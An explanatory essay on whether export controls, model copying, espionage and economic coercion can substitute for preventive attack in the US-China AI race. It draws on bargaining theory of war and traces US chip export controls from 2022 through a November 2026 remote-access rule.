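# Measures Short of War in AI Competition: Export Controls, Copying, Espionage and Economic Coercion as Alternatives to Preventive Attack

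## Why might a state consider attacking a rival's AI program?

Measures short of war are ways for one state to harm or outpace another without an open armed attack. In the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), they include limits on the sale of computer chips, the copying of AI models, espionage and trade retaliation. These tools are old, but they matter more now because some strategists fear that a state watching its rival pull ahead in AI would use force while it still could. According to the substitution argument, states will not need to attack because lesser measures achieve enough. Critics answer that these measures create hostility and can themselves lead to fighting. Much depends on how strong the temptation to attack is, and political scientists had a theory of that temptation long before anyone applied it to AI.

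### Fighting now or fighting later

A preventive war is an attack that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a preemptive war responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated preemption with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to shoot. A preventive war, by contrast, may respond to a danger that is ten years away. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

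Fearon thought preventive motives were the more common of the two. He quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared how Russia would use its growing military power.

War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting would. An explanation for war therefore has to show why the two sides do not strike a deal. A small example shows how the settlement can fail.

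Suppose that two states have to share a future worth 10, and that they divide it in proportion to their strength. The leader has 0.6 of the strength today and its rival 0.4. Soon the leader's portion will fall to 0.3. A war now would fix the division for good, but it would cost each side 2. For the leader:

- fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4;
- waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

So the leader attacks. If war cost each side 4 instead, fighting would yield 2 and the leader would wait. The tipping point is a cost of 3, which is what the leader stands to lose from the shift (a 0.3 fall in strength times 10).

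Yet both sides could do better than war. The rival gets only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the leader more than 4 and less than 8, such as an even split. But after the shift the rival will hold 0.7 of the strength and will have good reason to demand 7. It can promise today to stop at 5, but no court or police force can enforce that promise. This is known as the commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight now.

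A declining state may attack a rising rival even if neither is greedy or misinformed. It need not even expect the rival to attack. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

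Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive war, preemption and disputes over territory that strengthens whoever holds it. In all three, peace can break down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Speed matters because a rising state can offer its rival only what it has at the time. If a fall of 0.3 in the rival's power takes thirty years, a modest concession each year can make up for it. If the fall comes in one step, the rising state may not have enough to compensate its rival in advance.

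The leader's 3 for waiting also depends on an assumption about the later bargaining. After the shift, a war costing each side 2 would leave the leader with 1 and the rival with 5, so avoiding war saves 4 of the 10. Division by strength splits that 4 evenly, which gives the leader its 3. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands and takes all 4, so the leader would end up with 1 and attacking looks better still. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, so the leader would keep 5 and prefer to wait. A real government cannot know in advance how the bargaining will go, and a pessimistic one will lean towards war.

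The theory fits some cases poorly. In both models, rising states keep the peace because they gain strength by waiting, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that fought. Fearon did not think that preventive fears alone caused the war of 1914. Those fears made German leaders more willing to take risks, though they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon also thought a rising state might avert a preventive war by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they gained territory and allowed their neighbours "compensation".

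### Why AI might shift power quickly

Ordinary economic growth shifts the balance of power over decades, and the worry is that AI could shift it in a few years. Most of that worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Current AI models learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that for at least a decade, developers have improved these models by using ever more data and compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs the models.

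The speed would come from AI that does AI research. Better systems would help build still better ones, along with better chips and more factories to make them, and the process could feed on itself in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues see an early stage of this in the work AI coding agents already do for AI engineers. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Many forecasters have since shortened their estimates and now expect AGI within a decade.

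According to Mueller, advocates of advanced AI expect it to give its owner military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. Some also predict a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting reward.

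If such an advantage is possible, the commitment problem gets worse. A state that breaks a treaty today loses trade, allies and reputation. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that no one could impose those penalties on a state that had already outgrown the rest of the world. Patell and Guest add that a government's good conduct now is weak evidence of how it would behave later, when it would face far fewer constraints and might have different leaders. Private ownership of the leading American laboratories does little to reassure rivals. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

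### Doubts about the shift

Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. His essay appears in the 2025 collection published by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. To remove that fear, AGI would have to allow either a first strike that disarms the enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test beforehand. Meanwhile, the threatened state can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own territory.

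Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons protect weak states. Its population is 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that even enormous growth from AGI would give a country limited leverage over a nuclear rival. In terms of the numbers above, the leader's strength might fall by much less than 0.3, while the losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than 3.

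Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar view of conventional war. Clever plans against a capable enemy are still gambles: Germany's attack on France in 1940 could have ended with the German forces encircled if French and British commanders had recognized the plan sooner. Opponents develop countermeasures to fast machines, some as simple as the nets that both sides in Ukraine hang to stop drones. Winning on the battlefield also does not determine who governs afterwards, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

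These arguments are strong evidence that AGI would not let one great power conquer another, but they are a weaker answer to the fear Fearon described in 1995, that a state would have to accept a worse peace once its rival grew stronger. His later essay holds that a nuclear state can resist coercion on "sufficiently important matters". A much richer and better-armed rival might still get its way on lesser ones, such as trade terms or a marginal piece of territory.

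Estimates of how likely the shift is differ widely. Delaney puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 percent, while a reader who had spent part of a year on the question replied that it was below 10 percent. In the example, the leader keeps 6 if the shift never comes and gets 3 if it does, so fighting, at 4, is the better choice only if the leader thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely. Most governments today are probably far less confident than that.

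A state might consider an attack because of mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whatever the technology can actually do, and Weisiger allows that inflated claims could be destabilising if policymakers accept them. Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, and that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail.

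An attack would also have to work. Possible targets include chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them, and destroying some of these might not end a program. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a visible intelligence explosion could produce similar resolve.

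### Two motives for attack

Either the leader in AI or a laggard might attack. The leader might do so to keep a challenger from catching up, and the laggard to stop the leader from reaching AGI and becoming far more powerful. The same calculation applies to both. A laggard whose strength will fall from 0.4 to 0.1 attacks because it gets 2 from fighting, after losses of 2, and only 1 from waiting. No state has yet attacked another over AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war unlikely overall, but relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A laggard may also see no need to fight. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them through espionage, and rely on putting the technology to better use.

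### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but China follows closely. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026, New York Times) reports that Western experts put the American lead in models at around six months, and it describes chips as the one undeniable American advantage. China has been catching up despite American-led restrictions that deny it the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). Chinese progress had already put American policy under pressure by July, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The two countries' goals differ somewhat, however. Brookings' *China is running multiple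 AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress both to the constraints on their industry and to Beijing's priorities, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and both depend on advanced chips that come in large part from Taiwan, whose status they dispute.

Short of war, the United States can:

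- impose export controls, which are rules that forbid or license the sale of goods, software or services to named countries, firms or uses;
- press allies to close chokepoints, the stages of a supply chain where so few suppliers operate that their governments can cut others off;
- restrict Chinese access to American models and rented compute;
- spy on Chinese AI projects.

China can:

- follow fast, letting American firms pay for discovery and reproducing the results soon afterwards at lower cost;
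- use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- steal designs, code or models through espionage;
- withhold materials and market access that American and allied companies need.

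## When can a cheaper tool take the place of a preventive war?

A government that fears a rival's rise can do more than attack or wait. Kenkel and Schram (2023) count sanctions, tariffs, support for the rival's enemies, cyberattacks, drone strikes and low-level fighting among the options between war and peace. Some of these options amount to economic prevention, the use of trade restrictions to stop or slow a rival's rise. A preventive war would serve the same aim by force. According to the substitution argument, a state will choose a measure short of war over an attack if four conditions hold:

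- the measure reduces the coming shift in power enough;
- it costs the state less than war would;
- the state can keep it up for as long as the danger lasts;
- the target does not answer it with war.

### The conditions in numbers

Take again the two states that must divide a future worth 10. The leader's strength is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and a war would cost each side 2. Now suppose the leader can also impose export controls, which cost it 0.5 in lost sales. Its choices look like this:

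| What the leader does | Strength it keeps | Cost to the leader | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fights | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Imposes strong controls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Imposes weak controls | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A leader does better with strong controls than with a preventive war. Weak controls are better than waiting but worse than war, so a leader that has only weak controls still attacks. With the values assumed here, controls can replace war only if they keep the leader's strength above 0.45, which means preventing more than half of its decline.

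The rival can also choose to fight. Under the strong controls it ends up with half the strength and gets 5, less whatever harm the controls do to it. Fighting now would give it 2, so it fights only if the harm exceeds 3. The leader therefore needs controls that greatly reduce the rival's future power but do little harm to anything else the rival values. That is difficult when the rival's weapons and its ordinary economy depend on the same goods.

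A laggard can compare copying with fighting in the same way. If it would get 2 from fighting and 1 from waiting, and copying the leader's technology would keep its strength at 0.3 instead of 0.1, then copying gives it 3 minus the cost of copying. It has no reason to attack unless that cost is more than 1.

### Sanctions that slow a rise

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, built a formal model of this choice. Two states bargain while power shifts between them. Either can accept the other's terms or go to war, and sanctions are also available. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, sanctions in the model reduce consumption in both countries but shift military power towards the country that imposes them.

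McCormack and Pascoe found that sanctions can make a shift in power more gradual when it would otherwise lead to preventive war. This helps because, as Powell showed, a rising state can compensate its rival more easily for a gradual loss than for a sudden one.

In the model, moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or very destructive ones can raise it. Weak sanctions barely change the balance of power, so the state that imposed them still has a reason to attack, and both sides have lost some of the trade that made peace worth keeping. Very harsh sanctions turn the target into a declining state, which may arm quickly or attack before the sanctions take hold. The standard example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, after the Americans had cut off its oil. An embargo's severity depends on how much the target relies on the trade, so a measure that barely affects one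 country could ruin another.

McCormack and Pascoe discuss two cases in which governments used sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the American embargo on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown dramatically before the embargo, but its forces depended on Western weapons and spare parts, and once the supply stopped, it had to use poor replacements. According to Peace Science Digest, only 12 of Iran's 500 helicopters still worked by the end of the war. Iran had ordered 1,500 tanks before the war and ended up with 184, and it got less than a quarter of the aircraft it had budgeted for. The embargo weakened Iran's forces without being so severe that Iran attacked to escape it.

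The case shows that an embargo can wear down an army that runs on imported parts. It is weaker evidence that the embargo replaced a war. Iran was fighting Iraq throughout, so it must have lost some of those helicopters in battle, and it had little to spare for attacking the United States. The figures also don't show whether the United States would have attacked Iran without the embargo.

McCormack and Pascoe answer that kind of doubt. A state that uses sanctions to contain a rival is trying to hold its position, so the sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them, not against how things stood before. In the example, strong controls help the leader even though it still loses ground, because it falls from 0.6 to 0.5 instead of to 0.3.

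The standard is right, but it makes the theory hard to test because nobody can observe a war that did not happen. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014. Peace Science Digest credited the sanctions with preventing a large escalation up to then, but Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The sanctions may have delayed the invasion or had little effect on it.

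Cutting trade can also make war more likely, because countries then have less trade to lose by fighting. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) combined a model of trade with one of diplomacy and war and fitted it to Russia and Ukraine. It found that Ukraine's move away from trade with Russia after 2014 reduced Ukraine's exposure to the economic costs of war but made war more likely. In the example, if the controls cut the rival's cost of war from 2 to 1, the rival gets 3 from fighting instead of 2 and will put up with harm of only 2 before it attacks.

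### Low-level force as a substitute

Some political scientists have extended the argument from sanctions to minor military operations, which they call hassling. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, challenged the common view that such operations are destabilising and argued that they can avert a preventive war. Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, asked why states tolerate fighting that is damaging and settles nothing. Both sides would gain if they stopped for good, but because of the commitment problem, a complete halt might lead to a larger war. Continued friction uses up some of what the rising state would gain, so its rival has less to fear from waiting.

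Limited pressure may also help a declining state judge its rival's intentions. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to seem friendly until it is strong. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, limited containment reduces the reward for pretending, so a rising state's cooperation is better evidence of good intentions. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, likewise argue that limited conflict can prevent a larger one and help potential adversaries build trust.

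These results depend on what each side knows. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram studied a rising state that chooses how fast to grow without knowing how well its rival can hassle it, so it cannot tell what pace will provoke a response. In that setting, a rival's greater capacity for hassling can lead the rising state to react in ways that make matters worse. Cyberweapons fit this setting because they have to be kept secret. A state that reveals how it would break into a system lets the other side repair it.

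Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on this kind of sabotage in AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their proposal requires each state to believe that its rivals can carry out such sabotage, but those rivals have reason to hide that capability. Schram's model gives reason to worry about this problem.

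### How long the tool has to last

Sanctions tend to weaken over time. IGCC's *Between Power and Promise*, from a University of California institute on global conflict, argues that they work only with broad international backing or market dominance. Targets also adapt, and a country that can no longer buy a weapon may learn to make a different one. Sadeghi Boroujerdi (2026), in *Mosaic of Deterrence*, writes that financial sanctions and technology limits on Iran and other targets of American pressure often changed what those states could do rather than simply reducing it.

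Suppose the strong controls keep the leader at 0.5 for only the first half of the future, after which it falls to 0.3. The leader gets 2.5 from the first half and 1.5 from the second. Subtracting the 0.5 it loses by imposing the controls leaves 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would get from war. With these numbers, the controls must last for more than three-quarters of the future to be the better choice.

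But the effects of an attack can also wear off. The example assumes that a war settles the division for good, and bombing a few data centres probably wouldn't, since the rival could rebuild them. If an attack kept the leader at 0.6 for only half the future and still reduced its payoff by 2, the leader would end up with only 2.5. It would do better to impose the leaky controls, or even to do nothing. The substitution argument is therefore much stronger against an attack that would only delay the rival than against one that could end the competition.

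The government using the tool must also be able to tell that it is working. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s achieved more than most people thought at the time. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons programs that Iraq no longer had. Controls on AI could have the same problem, because a government cannot easily see how far they have set back a secret project.

### How likely is an attack over AGI?

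Alternatives to a preventive attack matter only if leaders would otherwise consider attacking. Burdette and Demelash try to estimate how strong the pressure for a preventive attack over AGI would be. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their study: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here means either war or extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger. A leader who thinks conflict is certain has little reason to value a peaceful delay, even if export controls might provide one at low cost.

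*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines three scenarios for preventive military action. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to develop and adopt it will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight.

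The finding about monopolies is mildly encouraging for economic prevention. A state that already has AGI and wants to keep it from others probably also controls some of the inputs they need, so it can try export controls before attacking. A laggard that fears a rival's monopoly can seldom cut off the leader's supplies and has to rely on copying, espionage or retaliation.

However, a leader that expects a larger fall in its strength is both more likely to attack and less likely to be satisfied with controls. The strong controls in the example stop two-thirds of the leader's fall. If the leader expected to drop from 0.6 to 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same controls would leave it with a strength of about 0.43 and a result of 3.8, and it would again prefer war. Controls that are strong enough for a moderate shift may therefore be too weak for the shift people fear most.

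In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak argue that war is unlikely partly because adopting AI well matters more than inventing it first. If so, arriving second does not doom a state, and a rival's breakthrough is a poor reason for war. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Jacob Stokes similarly argues that AGI would not automatically give its owner power. The owner would have to find valuable tasks for it and do them more cheaply than by other means, which might not always be possible.

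According to RAND's summary, the Bulletin article also predicts that older restraints will hold, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Preventive war is only one of the article's six paths to conflict. Export controls would do nothing about others, such as accidents with military AI, bad advice from AI systems, and leaders who start conflicts abroad to distract from upheaval at home.

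*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and well informed, they will treat a rival's project as a threat to their existence that requires military intervention. Much of the disagreement is about whether those conditions hold. Burdette and Demelash agree that such beliefs would be dangerous, but they think war is unlikely overall. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that both sides can hold back and would do better if they did, so it does not recommend war either.

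Governments could also make a preventive attack less tempting without restricting anyone. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that an attack would achieve less, and Frelinger and Mueller base a whole strategy on such resilience. Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. They think this would be hard if the rivals were already sure of the worst, but more promising if they were unsure, because a little reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

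### When the tools come before force

The main objection to the substitution argument is that states often use these tools before force or alongside it. CNAS recommends in a single list that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

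Stokes went further at an online event in September 2026, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026). He listed options ranging from diplomacy, intelligence and cyber operations to military strikes on Chinese data centres, though he acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and attack American bases in the region and the United States itself in response.

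Countries have moved from sanctions to war before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, sanctions severely damaged Iraq's economy, but it gave up no territory. An American-led coalition then drove it out by force, although some argued that the sanctions needed more time. Iran, the model case for moderate sanctions, was under American sanctions for most of the following decades, and the United States still went to war with it. By September 2026, that war had taken what CNAS described as a tremendous toll on the American munitions stockpile.

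A defender of the argument can reply that the order of events proves little, because governments impose sanctions on the countries they are most likely to fight, and some of those disputes will end in war whatever the sanctions do. And while controls hold, the leader gains nothing by going to war. In the example, it has already secured half the future, and fighting would only win it the same half and lower its payoff by a further 2.

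The reply is weaker when the leader expects the controls to fail. Suppose the leader has a strength of 0.5 that is about to drop to 0.3, a future worth 10 is still to be divided, and the leader's losses from war would be 2. It gets 3 whether it fights or waits, so it has no clear reason to attack. But if years of sanctions have weakened the rival's army and cut the leader's losses from war to 1, it gets 4 from fighting. Sanctions that weaken a rival's defences and then start to fail could make an attack more tempting than if the rival had kept its full strength.

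Another difficulty is that governments may impose controls when they would never have gone to war. If the leader thinks the shift in power is only 50 percent likely, waiting is worth 4.5 on average, fighting is worth 4 and strong controls are worth 5. The leader therefore imposes controls, but without that option it would have waited. With these numbers, the leader prefers controls to waiting once it puts the chance of the shift above one in four, but without controls it would attack only if it put the chance above two in three. Between those two points, controls replace waiting, and if they provoke the rival into fighting, they have caused a war that the leader would not have started.

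## How do US chip controls work as economic prevention?

US controls on advanced chips are the main example of economic prevention in AI. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and a few companies in the United States and allied countries supply the best chips and the tools to make them. Since October 2022, the US government has used that position to hold back China's AI industry.

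### The chip supply chain

A few suppliers dominate each of the stages that matter most for AI chips:

| Stage | What it provides | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Programs for laying out billions of transistors | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, with most of their staff for this work in the United States |
| Chip design | The plan of the processor | Nvidia and AMD (United States) |
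| Chipmaking tools | Machines that print, etch and inspect circuits | ASML (Netherlands), along with American and Japanese firms |
| Advanced fabrication | The finished processor | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory that feeds the processor data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

The most important tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML makes the kind that prints the finest patterns. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) reports that ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands from subsystems built in California and Connecticut, and that one laser has more than 450,000 parts. The paper also cites an estimate that TSMC makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips that American companies design. China has its own chokepoint at the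 start of the chain because it holds much of the supply of critical raw materials such as rare earths.

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. A country that can make good processors but not this memory cannot make a good AI chip.

### How an American rule reaches foreign goods

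Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach customers without entering the United States. The United States controls them through its foreign direct product rules, which extend American export law to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Each rule has two parts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). One defines the products covered, such as chips above a certain speed made with American tools or software. The other defines the destinations, uses or customers that trigger the rule.

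Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and asks a Taiwanese factory to make it. The chip meets the first part of the rule because the factory uses American machines, and the second because the chip is going to China. The factory therefore needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

A foreign factory obeys US chip controls because it could otherwise lose its American equipment. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen noted that every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American technology. Many of the machines need constant repairs and advice from the companies that sold them. The United States had already used this method against HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese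 company Huawei, and forced it out of the market for several years.

### Tighter rules, 2022 to 2024

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied this power at several stages at once. Stopping only the sale of finished chips would have handed Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, who could have used the money to catch up. Allen described how the rules blocked each of the ways around a ban:

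- China could no longer buy the most powerful AI chips.
- Chinese firms could not have similar chips made abroad, and those on a government blacklist lost access to American design software.
- Chinese factories could not buy the American tools for making advanced chips.
- Chinese toolmakers could not buy American parts to build such tools themselves.

Most of these controls were formally licensing requirements, but the government told sellers to expect refusals. The chip controls covered only chips that were both very fast and had very fast connections to other chips. Chips for game consoles remained legal because a console needs only one, while developers link thousands together to train AI.

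US limits on chipmaking equipment depended on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, since Chinese factories could otherwise have turned to suppliers in those countries. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for some of the next-best machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment. Neither government named China in its rules.

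Nvidia designed new chips for China with connections just slow enough to stay within the US limits. The bureau therefore dropped the connection test in October 2023 and relied on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, the level at which the strictest controls begin, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Chips that score as low as 1,600 also fall under these controls if their performance per unit of area is high enough.

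The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese companies abroad. Allen had warned that the 2022 controls did not cover Chinese-owned data centres in countries such as India. From November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that this requirement was still in force in mid-2026.

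In December 2024 the bureau added two more foreign direct product rules and new limits on high-bandwidth memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The bureau also blacklisted another 140 organisations. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new rule on foreign-made tools because they had similar controls.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious export control a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have had easy access, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained cut off. The rule would also have controlled exports of some AI models. Industry and several partner countries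 protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits. It has about a seventh of the processing speed of Nvidia's best chips of that generation, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale to China. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

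A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) put the H200 decision into effect. Officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to show that exports would not leave American customers short or take up factory capacity those customers needed, and Chinese buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of any chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received. That cap is far looser than a policy meant to keep such chips out of China altogether.

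The government also used controls directly in bargaining. In September 2025 it expanded its blacklist to cover companies owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the expansion six weeks later for a year. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that in exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths and related goods. Shortly before the year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

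### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy, for example in a Malaysian data centre. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and had confirmed that view in 2014.

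On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to close this gap, which took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order now requires. It makes four main changes.

Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already serves them has 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Officials will consider applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

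The rule sets the limit at a combined TPP of 12 million. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach it. Bradford and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it had matched ChatGPT's results with about 2,000 of Nvidia's lower-performance chips. If those were H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections but full processing speed, their combined TPP would have been more than two and a half times the new limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that data centres working together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites.

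Second, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licensing rules.

Third, factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls. Fourth, the rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, but the five-country requirement revives part of the diffusion rule's approach by again limiting sales to friendly countries in order to keep chips from China.

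### Is "economic preventive war" a fair name?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest statement of a preventive aim three weeks before the October 2022 controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The United States could widen its lead by slowing China as well as by moving faster itself.

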